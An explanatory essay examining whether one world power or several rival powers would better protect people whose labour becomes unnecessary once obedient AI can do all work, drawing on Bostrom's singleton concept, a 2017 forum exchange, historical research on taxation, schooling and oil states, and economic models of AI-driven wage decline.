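# One power or many after aligned AI: would people who are no longer needed still be cared for?

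## The argument for several powers and the reply to it

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) safety distinguish whether an AI system reliably does what the people in charge of it want from who those people are. Both sides of the dispute over one power or many assume that AI systems obey, and disagree about what then happens to everyone outside the controlling group.

A government or company whose AI systems design its weapons, write its software, run its factories and audit its accounts has little use for soldiers, clerks or engineers. A nurse in that world may still have a vote on paper, but neither her work nor her refusal to work changes how strong the government is. Whether anyone in charge looks after her depends on something other than her usefulness. One argument is that she would be safer if several such governments or companies existed than if one ruled everything. The reply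 is that she loses her usefulness in either case, and that rivals who fear each other have less to spare for her.

### The terms of the dispute

Narrowly aligned AI reliably does what its controllers want, where those controllers are only part of humanity. The forum post *The default outcome for aligned AGI still looks pretty bad* distinguishes in this way between what an AI's creator wants and what humans in general want (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can). One commenter there conjectured that the two cases do not differ technically, since a system that can interpret one person's wishes can interpret many people's, and that the outcome depends on the institutions around AI projects. Even AI that obeys a country's elected government is narrowly aligned from the standpoint of everyone who lives elsewhere.

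A power here is any state, firm or group that controls enough advanced AI to act independently of the others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "singleton" for a world with only one power, borrowing the set theory term for a set with one member. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, internal or external, and effectively controls the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach.

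The definition does not require a singleton to be a tyranny. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a friendly superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. He also allows for singletons without a government in the ordinary sense. Suppose that people who follow a certain moral code favour others who follow it, and that they can monitor and enforce compliance. Outsiders then gain by joining, and the code may spread until everyone follows it. If it is detailed enough to coordinate behaviour across the world, it counts as a singleton too. A singleton can also contain many independent groups with clashing aims, as a liberal democracy does. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as stopping an arms race.

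A multipolar outcome is a world with several independent powers, none able to dominate the rest. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form, and that surveillance and similar technologies might make it permanent. The choice between the two outcomes matters in large part because a mistake about a singleton might be impossible to correct.

### An objection in a post about immigration

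The argument in this form and the reply to it both appear near the end of a long post about visas. The post, *Strategic High Skill Immigration* (Gentzel, 2017), proposes that the United States make citizenship easier to obtain for highly skilled people. GreaterWrong (2017), an alternative interface to the discussion forum LessWrong, dates the post 6 December 2017 and gives the username as "Gentzel". Judging by the surname and subject matter, this is probably Matthew Gentzel. According to MATS's profile page *Matthew Gentzel*, he works on nuclear weapons policy at the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy and was earlier a policy researcher with OpenAI. The post uses "we" throughout, so it may have co-authors.

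The objection came up because the proposal favours concentrating power. Gentzel reasoned that talented people move to countries that respect them, and that those countries then pull further ahead in AI and other transformative technologies. A wide lead eases the pressure to race and frees resources for safe design. Regulation is also easier inside one state, which can enforce its rules, than among many states that can each defect. But a reader who thinks that concentrated power would turn out badly for ordinary people, once AI has taken over their work, has a reason to reject the whole plan.

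Gentzel stated the objection and the answer in a few lines. Spelled out, the objection runs:

1. In the past, cooperation and mutual benefit were the way to gain the most power, so larger and more inclusive societies tended to be the stronger ones.
2. That gave societies an incentive to include more people and to let them share in the gains.
3. Once AI solves problems better than people do, human intelligence adds little to a power's strength, and the incentive weakens.
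4. A few people can then benefit at the expense of the many, and can keep doing so in the long run.
5. A multipolar outcome may therefore be preferable to a singleton.

The reply runs:

6. People lose their usefulness whatever the number of powers.
7. The rulers of a singleton have no rivals to fear, so they are freer to make the world as they think it should be.
8. Competing powers have less room for manoeuvre and more incentive to put everything into survival or dominance, which leaves a smaller surplus for other humans. (Surplus here means what a power has left after paying for its own survival and its competition with rivals.)
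9. For a competing power, taking care of people without high strategic value could be a liability, so competitors might be less altruistic.

Strategic value is what a person adds to a power's ability to survive or win, and is separate from the person's moral worth. The argument is only that several powers "may be preferable", and the reply is only that care "could be a liability".

### The missing premise

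Steps 1 to 4 of the objection don't support the preference for several powers in step 5. They explain why inclusion would erode, but the number of powers plays no part in that explanation. If rulers stop needing people because machines outperform them, that applies to each of five rulers as much as to a single one. The reply in step 6 is based on this gap.

A defender can repair the argument by adding the premise that having several powers protects people even after they are no longer useful. Bostrom had already listed possible protections of this kind when discussing the drawbacks of a singleton. When one state stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system, others may overtake it, invade it or intervene. Some of its people may emigrate. Inventions from elsewhere may eventually reach it, and the example of more flourishing societies may inspire reform or revolution. None of these mechanisms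 would operate in a bad singleton. Commenters on Gentzel's post made the related points that people need autonomy to be happy and that nobody could correct a sole ruler's abuses.

Some of this list may not hold under narrowly aligned AI. Emigration protects people only if another country will admit them, and the rivalry over migrants that Gentzel described is for talent the receiving country can use. The post also addresses the worry that a dictator might seize the country where most of the talent has gathered. Gentzel wrote that a totalitarian regime would have to restrict the movement of labour and keep multinational companies happy, which partly deters the worst policies. This answer has the same weakness, because a regime whose machines do the work has less to fear from departing workers, though it might still care about departing capital. The influence of a better-run neighbour's example,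 however, does not depend on the neighbour wanting anyone's labour.

### Gaps in the reply

The reply also has gaps. It infers from the freedom of a singleton's rulers that everyone else would benefit, but that freedom doesn't determine what the rulers want. A commenter on *The default outcome for aligned AGI still looks pretty bad* argued that power mostly lets people do what they were already inclined to do, and pointed to Bill Gates as a billionaire who seems to sincerely use his fortune to help others. This gives some hope about some rulers, but it doesn't show that the world would get a ruler like that.

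How the singleton came about also matters. The best case in *The default outcome for aligned AGI still looks pretty bad* is a benevolent dictator who lets no one challenge his power and protects everyone else's welfare. The more likely case, it argues, is a fight over resources among several people with early access to the strongest systems, which selects for willingness to do whatever winning takes. This agrees with Gentzel about the effects of competition, but it also counts against singletons that emerge from a fight. Bostrom argued that a singleton people set up in advance could distribute benefits more fairly than one that an individual or group forms after gaining a decisive technological lead. Step 7 compares an established singleton with a continuing contest but doesn't consider how such a contest could produce a singleton.

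A smaller surplus may also still be enough to support everyone. Another commenter on the same post expected controllers of advanced AI to provide material abundance for all through something like a basic income, because the cost to them would be negligible and only active sadism would stop them. The commenter was less sure whether population growth would eventually shrink each person's allowance. This is conjecture, and the commenter gave no figure, but the reply does depend on how much of its output a power would have to spend on decent provision. If that share is tiny, rivalry would have to be very intense to make it unaffordable.

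A little arithmetic separates the parts. Let *Y* be the total output of all the powers, *C* what they spend on security and competition, and *a* the share of the remainder that they give away. People without strategic value then receive

*a* × (*Y* − *C*).

In an invented example, a singleton that produces 100 units, spends 10 on security and gives away 1 per cent of the rest provides 0.9 units. Five rivals that produce 100 units between them, spend 80 on competing and give away 10 per cent of the rest provide 2 units. If they gave at equal rates, the singleton would provide 4.5 times as much as the rivals. Step 8 is a claim about *C*, but the reply also needs a claim about *a* to reach its conclusion. Step 9 offers one only as a possibility.

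### Two reasons for treating people well

Step 9 is about altruism, while the objection is about instrumental care. Altruism means giving something up to help others without expecting an advantage in return. Instrumental care means treating people well because their work, taxes, military service or consent is useful. A government that funds schools to get better engineers provides instrumental care, and the pupils benefit whatever its motive.

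In most of Gentzel's examples of good treatment, treating people well benefited the state. By Gentzel's account, the United States gained skilled people in the 1940s at the expense of Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union by being more "virtuous". It then drove out one of its own rocket scientists, Qian Xuesen. Officials accused him of communism, stripped him of his security clearance, held him under house arrest for five years and sent him to China, where he went on to direct missile development. Both cases concern valuable people, so they are little evidence of how states treat people from whom they expect nothing.

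Strategic value does not guarantee good treatment either. According to Gentzel, North Korea forces scientists to work on nuclear weapons in very unsafe conditions. Those scientists matter a great deal to the state, but they cannot leave, and they lack leverage, meaning something they could withhold from the state or some way to harm it if it treats them badly. Being useful leads to good treatment most reliably when people can also take their skills elsewhere or refuse to use them.

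A commenter under Gentzel's post observed that the world has long been multipolar and has still put enormous resources into things other than survival and dominance, and asked what would change. The reply in the thread was that keeping people motivated used to be essential to power, so some people in the most competitive systems got much of what they wanted. If that is correct, rival states cared for people largely because they needed them, and AI would remove that reason. The thread offers no way to tell how much of the care was altruistic and might therefore remain.

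### Sharing power among states and within them

Arguments for several powers are often appealing because of a different idea, that no small group should hold all the power in a society. The number of powers in the world can vary independently of how control is distributed inside each one.

| | Many people share control inside | A few people hold control inside |
|---|---|---|
| **Singleton** | A democratic world republic | A world dictatorship |
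| **Multipolar outcome** | Rival democracies | Rival dictatorships, or firms that answer to a few owners |

An ordinary person might well prefer a democratic world republic to a contest among dictatorships, and prefer rival democracies to a world dictatorship. An argument for or against several powers therefore has to compare one power with several under the same type of government, or it ends up comparing democracy with autocracy instead.

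Gentzel held that distributing power broadly inside a democracy helps keep the government aligned with its population but somewhat weakens its ability to act strategically over the long run. That weakness could matter a great deal in a tight contest. After rejecting the objection, Gentzel concluded that good institutions and altruistic officials may matter more than usual as technology lowers the value of most people's labour. This is a sensible lesson about the inside of governments, and it applies whether the world has one power or ten. However, it depends on whether institutions can still bind the people who control the AI when citizens have little left to withhold.

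### What would decide it

The 2017 exchange rests on claims about history, technology and motive that neither side tested. Step 1 assumes that states came to provide for ordinary people because they needed them. If other causes also contributed a lot, losing that need would do less damage. Step 3 assumes that AI can replace people as soldiers, officials and taxpayers as well as problem-solvers.

If both assumptions hold, the comparison between one power and several depends on a few further questions. Does having several powers give people any protection that does not rest on their usefulness? How much of their output do rivals use up in competing, and how much would it take to give everyone else a decent life? How much do people and states give when they gain nothing by it, and would generous powers lose ground over time to less generous ones? Could agreements or legal rights established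 while people still have leverage keep protecting them once they lose it?

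## Why states came to provide for ordinary people, and what happens when they need them less

The case for several powers starts from the claim that states drew power from the cooperation of large numbers of people, and treated those people better in order to get that cooperation. The way the world wars were fought shows that states depended on mass cooperation. It is harder to establish that this led them to treat people better, because schools, votes and pensions spread in the same decades as factories, cities, political parties and rising incomes, any of which could have contributed.

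Governments mainly needed military service, taxes and skilled work from ordinary people, who could provide them willingly, provide them badly or try to avoid providing them. A government could use force, which was expensive and often led to resentful soldiers and farmers hiding their harvests, or it could offer something in return.

### Bargaining over taxes and recruits

The historical sociologist Charles Tilly summed up his account of Europe as "War made the state, and the state made war." In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), he explained that a king at war needed money, food and men, but his subjects hid their goods, dodged the recruiters and sometimes revolted. Crushing all of them cost more than he could afford, so his officials bargained. They recognised assemblies, confirmed local rights and opened courts to complaints, and their successors added schools and pensions.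 Offices created to pay for one war usually remained after it ended. Tilly thought that much of modern citizenship grew out of such bargains, although few of the rulers who made them wanted citizens with rights.

People got more from a ruler when they could easily keep their property out of his reach. Robert Bates and Da-Hsiang Donald Lien (1985), in *A Note on Taxation, Development, and Representative Government*, modelled a ruler who taxes several kinds of property and found that owners of the most mobile kinds gain the most influence over policy. A merchant who could send his silver abroad would therefore have more influence than a peasant, whose field could not be moved.

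Being useful without such leverage could make people worse off. Evsey Domar (1970), in *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom*, pointed out that free workers command high wages where land is plentiful and labour is scarce. Landowners there gain the most from forcing workers to stay, if the government helps them. The Russian state helped because it relied on landowners for military service, and the landowners relied on peasants who kept leaving for the frontier. It took away the peasants' right to move when their labour was most valuable.

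Military rivalry later pushed Russia the other way. *Why Nations Fail* (Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, 2012) contrasts inclusive institutions, which let most people use their talents and share in political power, with extractive ones, which serve a small group. Inclusive societies grow richer, but rulers often accept a poorer country rather than risk losing power. The tsars held back railways and industry for fear of unrest until defeat in the Crimean War of 1853–56 showed them that backwardness weakened their army. Alexander II freed the serfs in 1861. A ruler without foreign enemies could have put off reform for much longer, and this is the best historical argument for having several powers.

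### Mass armies and taxes on the rich

Rivalry did not always require millions of soldiers. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, collected army sizes for thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000 and analysed 443 country-years of war. The average wartime army grew from about 95,000 men in the seventeenth century to 2.8 million in the twentieth. As a share of the population, however, armies barely changed for three hundred years, at 1.8 per cent in the seventeenth century, 1.6 in the eighteenth and 1.7 in the nineteenth, before rising to 3.4 per cent in the twentieth.

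Onorato and his co-authors argue that railways made mass armies possible by making them easier to supply. Before railways, someone had to carry an army's supplies to the battlefield, and an army that lived off the land starved once it had eaten the food in the surrounding district. They looked for a break in army size in 1859, when France first made significant use of railways in war, and found that armies after that date were on average about 2 million men larger and took in about 2 percentage points more of the population. They found no comparable break in 1789, which counts against the common view that the French Revolution created the mass army by inventing the nation in arms.

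After 1970, which Onorato and colleagues use as the date for effective cruise missiles, the share of the population under arms fell back to roughly its level before 1859. This estimate is less certain because great powers have fought few wars since then. When the researchers measured the technologies directly, countries with more railway track mobilised more people and countries with cruise missiles mobilised fewer. States that wanted large armies might have built more track for that purpose, but the researchers cite evidence that governments expecting war mostly took over existing railways and influenced their routes without adding to their length. They had no similar evidence for missiles.

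Large armies also changed who fought. Until well into the nineteenth century, most European states with conscription let the well-off avoid it through exemptions or by paying for a substitute. Prussia formally ended this in 1813, Austria in 1868, Russia in 1874, France in 1905 and Britain in 1916. Governments now asked nearly every family for service.

Taxes on the rich rose sharply soon afterwards. Daniel Hemel's *Taxation as Compensation*, a review of Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage's book *Taxing the Rich* (2016), reports their figures for the First World War. Between 1913 and 1920, the average top rate of income tax rose from 4 to 63 per cent in countries that mobilised, and from 10 to 17 per cent in countries that did not.

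The spread of voting explains these increases poorly. In 1900, advanced economies where all men could vote had lower top income tax rates on average than the others. In *Democracy, War, and Wealth*, Scheve and Stasavage used a difference-in-differences method to study inheritance taxes between 1816 and 2000, comparing changes in countries that mobilised en masse or widened suffrage with changes over the same period in countries that did not. They found very strong evidence that mass mobilisation raised these taxes and little evidence that wider suffrage did. Juliana Londoño Vélez reached the same conclusion about income tax in an analysis whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Does war drive progressive income taxation?* (2015). She counted a war as mass mobilisation if more than 2 per cent of the population served. Her data came partly from Scheve and Stasavage, so her result is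 not fully independent of theirs.

Scheve and Stasavage (2010), in *The Conscription of Wealth*, argue that mobilisation had this effect because it led people to demand a fairer division of the war's burdens. A state that conscripted young men, on this view, should also take money from the rich. They classified speeches about tax fairness in the British Parliament and found that the share presenting taxes on the rich as compensation for other burdens or privileges rose from under 6 per cent before the war to 62 per cent during it. Hemel offers a more material explanation. Armies needed able-bodied young men, and the poor and the middle class, who had most of them, could demand more in return. He admits that he can't tell whether the speeches changed policy or only made such a bargain look principled.

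On the first reading, people who are no longer useful lose their claim on the state, because a bargain over scarce soldiers ends when soldiers stop being scarce. On the second, an appeal to fairness could in principle survive, but this one depended on a sacrifice that the state no longer asks for. In Stanford News' *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs*, Scheve predicted that tax rates would not return to their high post-war levels, because future wars are more likely to be fought by drones and professional soldiers than by mass armies.

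Neither reading explains why high tax rates, one form of provision, lasted so many years after the emergency that produced them. Hemel observes that the top American income tax rate stayed above 90 per cent for more than a decade after the Korean War armistice, then fell to 70 per cent just as the United States was sending more troops to Vietnam. Habit and war debts may explain some of the delay.

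Mobilisation did not have the same effect everywhere either. Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, studied up to 18 countries and found that mass warfare raised the tax burden of the rich only where elites lacked the economic resources to prevent it. A high top tax rate is also an imperfect measure of how a state treats ordinary people, since the state can spend the money on munitions. And military service was only one of several routes to provision. Sweden, for example, stayed out of both world wars and still built one of the world's most generous welfare states.

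### Schools for soldiers and workers

Schooling is a better measure, because the benefit goes directly to children, who mostly have no power of their own. Aghion, Persson and Rouzet argued in *Education and Military Rivalry* (2012) that governments expanded primary schooling when they faced military rivals or threats from their neighbours.

France, for example, lost the battle of Sedan to Prussia in 1870, and many of its leaders blamed the defeat on Prussia's better schools. Jules Ferry, the education minister, abolished fees in public elementary schools in 1881 and made attendance compulsory a year later. The state built more than 17,000 schools. Dictation exercises taught children to pay taxes, obey the government and die for the country if necessary, so the schools served the army and the tax office as well as the pupils.

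American warships forced Japan to open to trade in the 1850s, and the new Meiji government introduced four years of compulsory schooling in 1872. Parents had not asked for it, and rioters destroyed at least two thousand schools, almost a tenth of the total. Even so, the share of school-age children in primary school rose from 28 per cent in 1873 to 98 per cent in 1910.

A later version of the study, by Aghion, Jaravel and colleagues (2014), also titled *Education and Military Rivalry*, tested the idea on 137 countries between 1830 and 2001. It measured the number of primary pupils per 10,000 inhabitants, which averaged 1,054. It compared each country with itself over time, left out years in which the country was at war, and counted it as having a rival if its leaders saw another state as a competitor, a threat and an enemy. Countries had about 55 more pupils per 10,000 inhabitants when they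 had a rival, or around 5 per cent of the average. If they had fought a war in the previous ten years, the difference was about 102.

Rivalry with other countries seems to have increased schooling mainly where someone at home could already hold the government to account. Aghion and his co-authors compared countries whose leaders faced substantial constraints, such as a legislature or independent courts, with countries whose leaders did not. Having a rival was associated with about 225 more pupils per 10,000 under constrained leaders and 20 fewer under unconstrained ones, though the second estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Without a rival, however, more democratic countries had fewer pupils than autocracies, which is evidence against the idea that voters simply demanded schools. Aghion and his co-authors suggest that elected leaders may not stay in office long enough to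 gain from teaching six-year-olds.

A government that wants a stronger nation might pick fights and build schools for the same reason, so the researchers also looked at quarrels between a country's neighbours and third countries, which raise the danger in a region without being the country's own choice. With this measure, the estimated effect rose to 837 pupils per 10,000, about fifteen times the original figure and nearly four-fifths of average enrolment. An effect that large is hard to believe, although the researchers suggest that errors in measuring rivalry had made the first estimate too small. They also acknowledge that most of the results lose statistical significance once they group the errors by country, to account for successive years in one country not being independent evidence. The journal version, *Education and military rivalry* (Aghion, Jaravel and colleagues, 2019), describes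 the link as an association. The direction of the effect is credible, especially alongside the French and Japanese cases, but its size remains uncertain.

The 2014 version also models why a ruling group would educate people outside it. War may come, and the chance of winning depends on effort by both the ruling group and everyone else. Education makes that effort easier. People fight harder if they expect to share in what they are defending, so constraints that guarantee them a share make education a better military investment. Aghion and colleagues call the indispensability of effort by people outside the ruling group a "pivotal assumption", without which the conclusions "change dramatically". They had in mind the difference between modern and medieval war.

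Employers had a similar reason to support schools. Oded Galor and Omer Moav's argument in *Das Human-Kapital* (2006) starts from the observation that one person can own a hundred machines but acquire only so much skill. As factories accumulated equipment, skilled workers to run it became the scarce input, and each machine earned more when more workers could read instructions or calculate. No single employer would pay to educate workers who might leave for a competitor, and poor families could not borrow the money for school. Capital owners therefore came to favour public schools even though they would pay much of the tax. As evidence, Galor and Moav cite the British Education Act of 1902, which drew more support from members of Parliament whose constituencies had more skill-intensive industry.

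This channel depends on the economy needing skilled people, not on war. It would work under a singleton that still needed them, but would stop working even among many rival states if their machines ran without people.

### How many supporters a ruler needs

People can also gain concessions by threatening to overthrow the government. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) ask why nineteenth-century elites gave away votes when they could have handed out money. Suppose the rich receive 60 per cent of a country's income, and a revolution would destroy 40 per cent of that country's income but give the rest to the poor. The poor would gain by revolting, because they would have 60 per cent of the original income instead of 40 per cent. The rich can offer transfers, but the poor know that these may stop once the threat of revolution has passed. Giving the poor the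 vote makes the promise believable, because it gives them control over future taxes.

If the poor can threaten revolt at almost any time, temporary transfers may be enough to prevent one, since stopping them would bring renewed unrest. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why imperial Germany, with its well-organised labour movement, introduced social insurance before full democracy. Adam Przeworski (2009), in *Conquered or Granted?*, surveyed suffrage extensions around the world and concluded that poorer men generally won the vote by fighting for it, while parties often supported votes for women because they expected to gain from them. People who contribute nothing to a state's strength may still have this kind of leverage, because it comes from the ability to disrupt.

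In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set out selectorate theory, which covers rulers of all kinds. The selectorate is everyone with some formal part in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the people whose support the leader needs to stay in power. That coalition is perhaps a few dozen generals and relatives in a dictatorship, and millions of voters in a democracy.

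Leaders can buy support with private rewards, such as contracts and cash, or with public goods that benefit everyone, such as clean water and safe streets. Which works better depends on how many supporters a leader needs, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a water system costs 1 million a year and is worth 10 a year to each person who uses it. A ruler with 50 supporters could instead give each of them 20,000, and they would prefer the cash. Split among 1 million supporters, the same money comes to 1 each, and they would prefer the water. The two options are equally attractive at 100,000 supporters, so even a purely selfish ruler would have reason to provide the water system if he needed more supporters than that.

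A leader can also pay supporters less when they are easy to replace. If a leader needs 50 people and could draw them from a selectorate of millions, any of the 50 who backs a challenger risks losing those payments, because the challenger may not keep them on. They will therefore accept less, which leaves more for the leader.

Larger coalitions generally go with better public services, but the effect of coalition size is difficult to separate from that of the rest of democracy. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, objected that the original tests had removed the influence of democracy incorrectly and that many results did not hold after a standard correction. The political scientists who proposed the theory replied the same year with new tests in which coalition size still mattered for many outcomes. The theory's logic seems sound for rulers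 who care mostly about staying in office, but it explains little about rulers who want to help people for other reasons.

In this theory, the number of rival states matters only indirectly, through the danger of losing a war. How well ordinary people are provided for depends mostly on how many of them a leader needs at home. By this reasoning, a singleton whose leader depends on the votes of billions would supply public goods, while ten rival firms with three controlling shareholders each would not.

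### States that live on oil

Oil states are the closest thing to a historical test of what happens when governments need their people less, because a small workforce, often foreign, can extract enough oil to fund a government. By analogy, some writers on AI warn of an "intelligence curse", in which machine labour gives governments an income that does not depend on their people.

In 1970, Hossein Mahdavy described governments that live largely on income from outside the domestic economy as rentier states. A rentier government taxes little, so it has less need to bargain with taxpayers and fewer officials who know what people own. It can buy off opponents and pay for police. Few people gain skills or organise at work, because the industry that earns the money employs few of them.

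In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross tested the political part of this with data on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. States that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, after allowing for income, religion and other differences, and the pattern held outside the Middle East. Ross found some support for each of three explanations: low taxes combined with generous spending, heavier spending on security forces, and a failure to develop the educated and specialised workforce that elsewhere pressed for democracy.

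Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, disputed this conclusion. Comparing oil states with other states cannot rule out that the oil states were autocratic long before they found oil. Haber and Menaldo instead used data going back as far as 1800 to follow individual countries as their dependence on oil and minerals rose and fell. Rising dependence did not make countries less democratic on average, and in some tests it was associated with slightly more democracy.

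Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change* that rulers received enough oil money for the mechanism to operate only once governments took control of the industry in the 1970s. For most of the twentieth century before then, foreign companies ran the industry in much of the world and kept a large part of the profits. Using Haber and Menaldo's own data, Andersen and Ross found that oil did hinder transitions to democracy after that decade. Their explanation fits the theory well, but critics can fairly object that they proposed the dividing date after seeing the earlier result. Oil income has probably helped existing autocrats stay in power since the 1970s, but the evidence that it turns democracies into autocracies is much weaker.

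Comparisons within one country avoid some of these problems. Francesco Caselli and Guy Michaels (2013), in *Do Oil Windfalls Improve Living Standards?*, studied Brazilian municipalities that received royalties, many from offshore oil fields that hardly affected local business. The royalties raised municipal budgets, and the municipalities reported spending more on housing, education, health and transport. Surveys of households and services found much smaller improvements than this spending should have produced, and in some areas none. Caselli and Michaels took this and other evidence to mean that officials diverted or wasted much of the money. The municipalities held competitive elections, so being able to vote was not enough to ensure that the revenue improved services.

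One explanation is that people watch tax money more closely because it was once their own. Brandon de la Cuesta, Helen Milner, Daniel Nielson and Stephen Knack (2019) tested this in *Oil and aid revenues produce equal demands for accountability as taxes in Ghana and Uganda*. They randomly varied whether participants considered government money from taxes, oil or foreign aid, and measured their willingness to take action to hold officials to account. The source of the money made little difference. But in an earlier study in an Indonesian district, *Keeping the Public Purse*, Laura Paler (2013) found that people who went through a realistic exercise of paying tax became more willing to monitor the budget and act against the incumbent.

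If the Ghana and Uganda result is the more typical one, citizens of oil states want accountability as much as anyone but lack a way to make the government comply. People angry about stolen taxes can evade them, which worries a government that depends on taxes, but people angry about stolen oil money have no payment to withhold. People living off the output of machines could likewise still care how it was spent but have no way to influence it.

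### Norway, the Gulf and Equatorial Guinea

Some governments with oil look after their people very well. By the time Norway found large oil fields in 1969, it had long been a democracy with strong courts, parties and trade unions. It saves its petroleum revenue in a public fund and limits how much governments draw from it each year. Norway shows that accountable institutions can survive a windfall. But it also collects high taxes on wages and spending and needs a skilled workforce, so we cannot learn from it what happens when a government has no use for its citizens' work.

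Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates come nearer to that. They levy no personal income tax, and foreigners do most of the work. Citizens still receive free schooling and health care, cheap energy, housing support and, very often, a government job. The ruling families have plenty of money and few citizens to divide it among, so generosity costs them relatively little. Kinship, religion, a sense of shared nationhood and fear of unrest may matter as well. When uprisings spread through the Arab world in 2011, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion in extra spending on its population.

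How well these countries have cared for people has depended more on citizenship than on usefulness. Foreign workers are far more useful to the economy than many citizens are, yet they have been treated much worse. Sponsorship rules long tied their right to stay to a particular employer, and they could not vote, strike freely or expect to become citizens.

Membership is not fully secure either. In 2024 the emir of Kuwait dissolved the elected parliament and suspended parts of the constitution, and the government has since taken citizenship from tens of thousands of people, many of them women who had gained it through marriage. They lost access to benefits and had no economic leverage to defend them.

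Equatorial Guinea also had a great deal of oil and a small population. Human Rights Watch (2017), in *Manna From Heaven?*, documented how its government poured money into construction projects that enriched officials while neglecting clinics and schools. The country could have afforded decent provision as easily as some Gulf states. Rulers who do not need their people appear to have wide freedom to be generous or negligent. This supports the claim that a singleton's rulers could act on their values, but it gives no assurance about what those values would be.

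### What rivalry did for people

Rivalry between European states did more for ordinary people once armies and factories needed large numbers of them to be healthy, literate and willing. By Onorato and colleagues' count, great powers were at war in 65 per cent of years in the seventeenth century and 60 per cent in the eighteenth, against 25 and 23 per cent in the next two centuries. Yet mass schooling and steep taxes on the rich arrived in the later, more peaceful period. Aghion and colleagues similarly note that rivalries had existed for centuries without producing mass schooling, and they estimate that rivalry raised enrolment only once a country had a certain amount of industry or urban population.

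Rival states invest in whatever helps them win. The same authors found that countries with a military rival extended their paved roads faster, regardless of how democratic they were. They also found that, at a given level of threat, higher military spending went with fewer children in school. Rival states spent money on children when they needed future soldiers, and on roads when their armies needed them. If machines become the best military investment, this history gives no reason to expect rivals to keep spending on people.

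The first step of the argument for several powers therefore holds up reasonably well, but its conclusion is weaker. Competition did often force states to include more people than their rulers wanted, and a single world power in 1850 might have left Russian serfs and French peasants as they were. But people benefited from this rivalry because they were useful to their states, and they benefited most where they already had some influence over their government. If people are no longer useful, rivalry would have to protect them in some other way.

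It is less clear how quickly provision would shrink. Western armies have needed far fewer people since the 1970s, and the United States ended conscription in 1973, but public social spending in the rich countries of the OECD rose from about 15 per cent of output in 1980 to about 20 per cent in the 2010s. Voters, pensioners and public employees defended the benefits that earlier generations had won. However, those governments still relied on their people as workers and taxpayers. Even the Gulf monarchies need people to staff their ministries, guard their palaces and produce their oil, and no government has yet been able to do without officials, guards and workers all at once.

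## How AI could end the dependence on people

Unlike oil, AI could in principle replace all the workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials that governments still need. Both sides of the dispute over one power or many assume that it will.

### Work and taxes

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine set out the economic part of the argument in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They think that states and large companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and can affect whether those in charge stay in power, through votes or the threat of revolt. A state builds schools and reliable courts because educated citizens with secure property earn more and pay more tax. A technology company does its engineers' laundry because they might otherwise leave for a competitor.

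Suppose a firm replaces its accountants with AI. The state loses the income tax on their wages. It can replace that money by taxing the profits of the firm, or of the companies that supply AI, chips and electricity, but teaching a child arithmetic no longer raises its revenue. Drago and Laine therefore expect states to spend less on people, and they suggest watching where governments get their money. Taxes on companies supplied 11.5 per cent of the average OECD state's revenue in 2022. Norway gets about 30 per cent of its revenue from oil and Saudi Arabia about 75 per cent. If rich countries came to depend as heavily on AI companies, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse had begun.

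They expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, partly because it could also replace soldiers and officials. AI would also keep improving, whereas oil eventually runs out, which gives a government some reason to develop other industries.

The argument explains incentives better than it predicts behaviour. Drago and Laine assume that powerful organisations do not look after people out of kindness, so people would have little except charity to rely on once the money stops. They also seem too confident that spending would fall in democracies, where a government facing an election has a reason to fund schools no matter who pays the taxes. Drago and Laine partly accept this, since they think democracy is probably necessary for escaping the curse.

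*The Intelligence Curse* does not fully support either one power or several. Drago and Laine expect several powers because they think AI will improve too gradually for the first developer to leave everyone else behind. They don't expect having several powers to keep people useful, and they warn that a state which taxed AI to give everyone an income could fall behind states that did not. These views match the reply to the case for several powers. But they also reject rule by a single power as extremely dangerous, because nobody could correct it.

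### Wages when machines can do all work

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models how wages would change as machines take over more work. It divides work into very small tasks and ranks them by how much computing a machine needs to do each one. Machines can do every task that needs less than a certain amount, and that amount rises over time. Because the tasks depend on one another, automation raises wages at first in this model. If robots do every job in a warehouse except one, for example, that job becomes more valuable as the warehouse adds robots.

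But as the line rises, workers crowd into fewer tasks. Eventually there are too many workers for the tasks that only people can do, and some have to do tasks that machines can also do. An extra worker is then worth no more than an extra machine, so the wage falls to what a machine earns its owner.

When this happens depends on how much machinery the economy has. With ten units of capital for every unit of labour, it happens once machines can do ten-elevenths of all tasks. In one such example, wages rise until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks. They begin to drop when that share reaches about 83 per cent, and they fall by around 85 per cent. Workers' pay would therefore rise almost continuously until shortly before the collapse.

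Korinek and Suh also simulated several futures. If some tasks always remain beyond machines and automation proceeds at a steady pace, output grows at about 2 per cent a year and wages grow roughly in step. If machines can do everything within 20 years, or within five, output eventually grows by 18 per cent a year but wages fall by nearly two-thirds. In another simulation, machines take over many tasks quickly but a long tail of difficult ones remains. Wages collapse, then begin to recover around the ninth year, once the economy has built enough machinery to make workers scarce again. Korinek and Suh chose the parameters for illustration and do not say which future is most likely.

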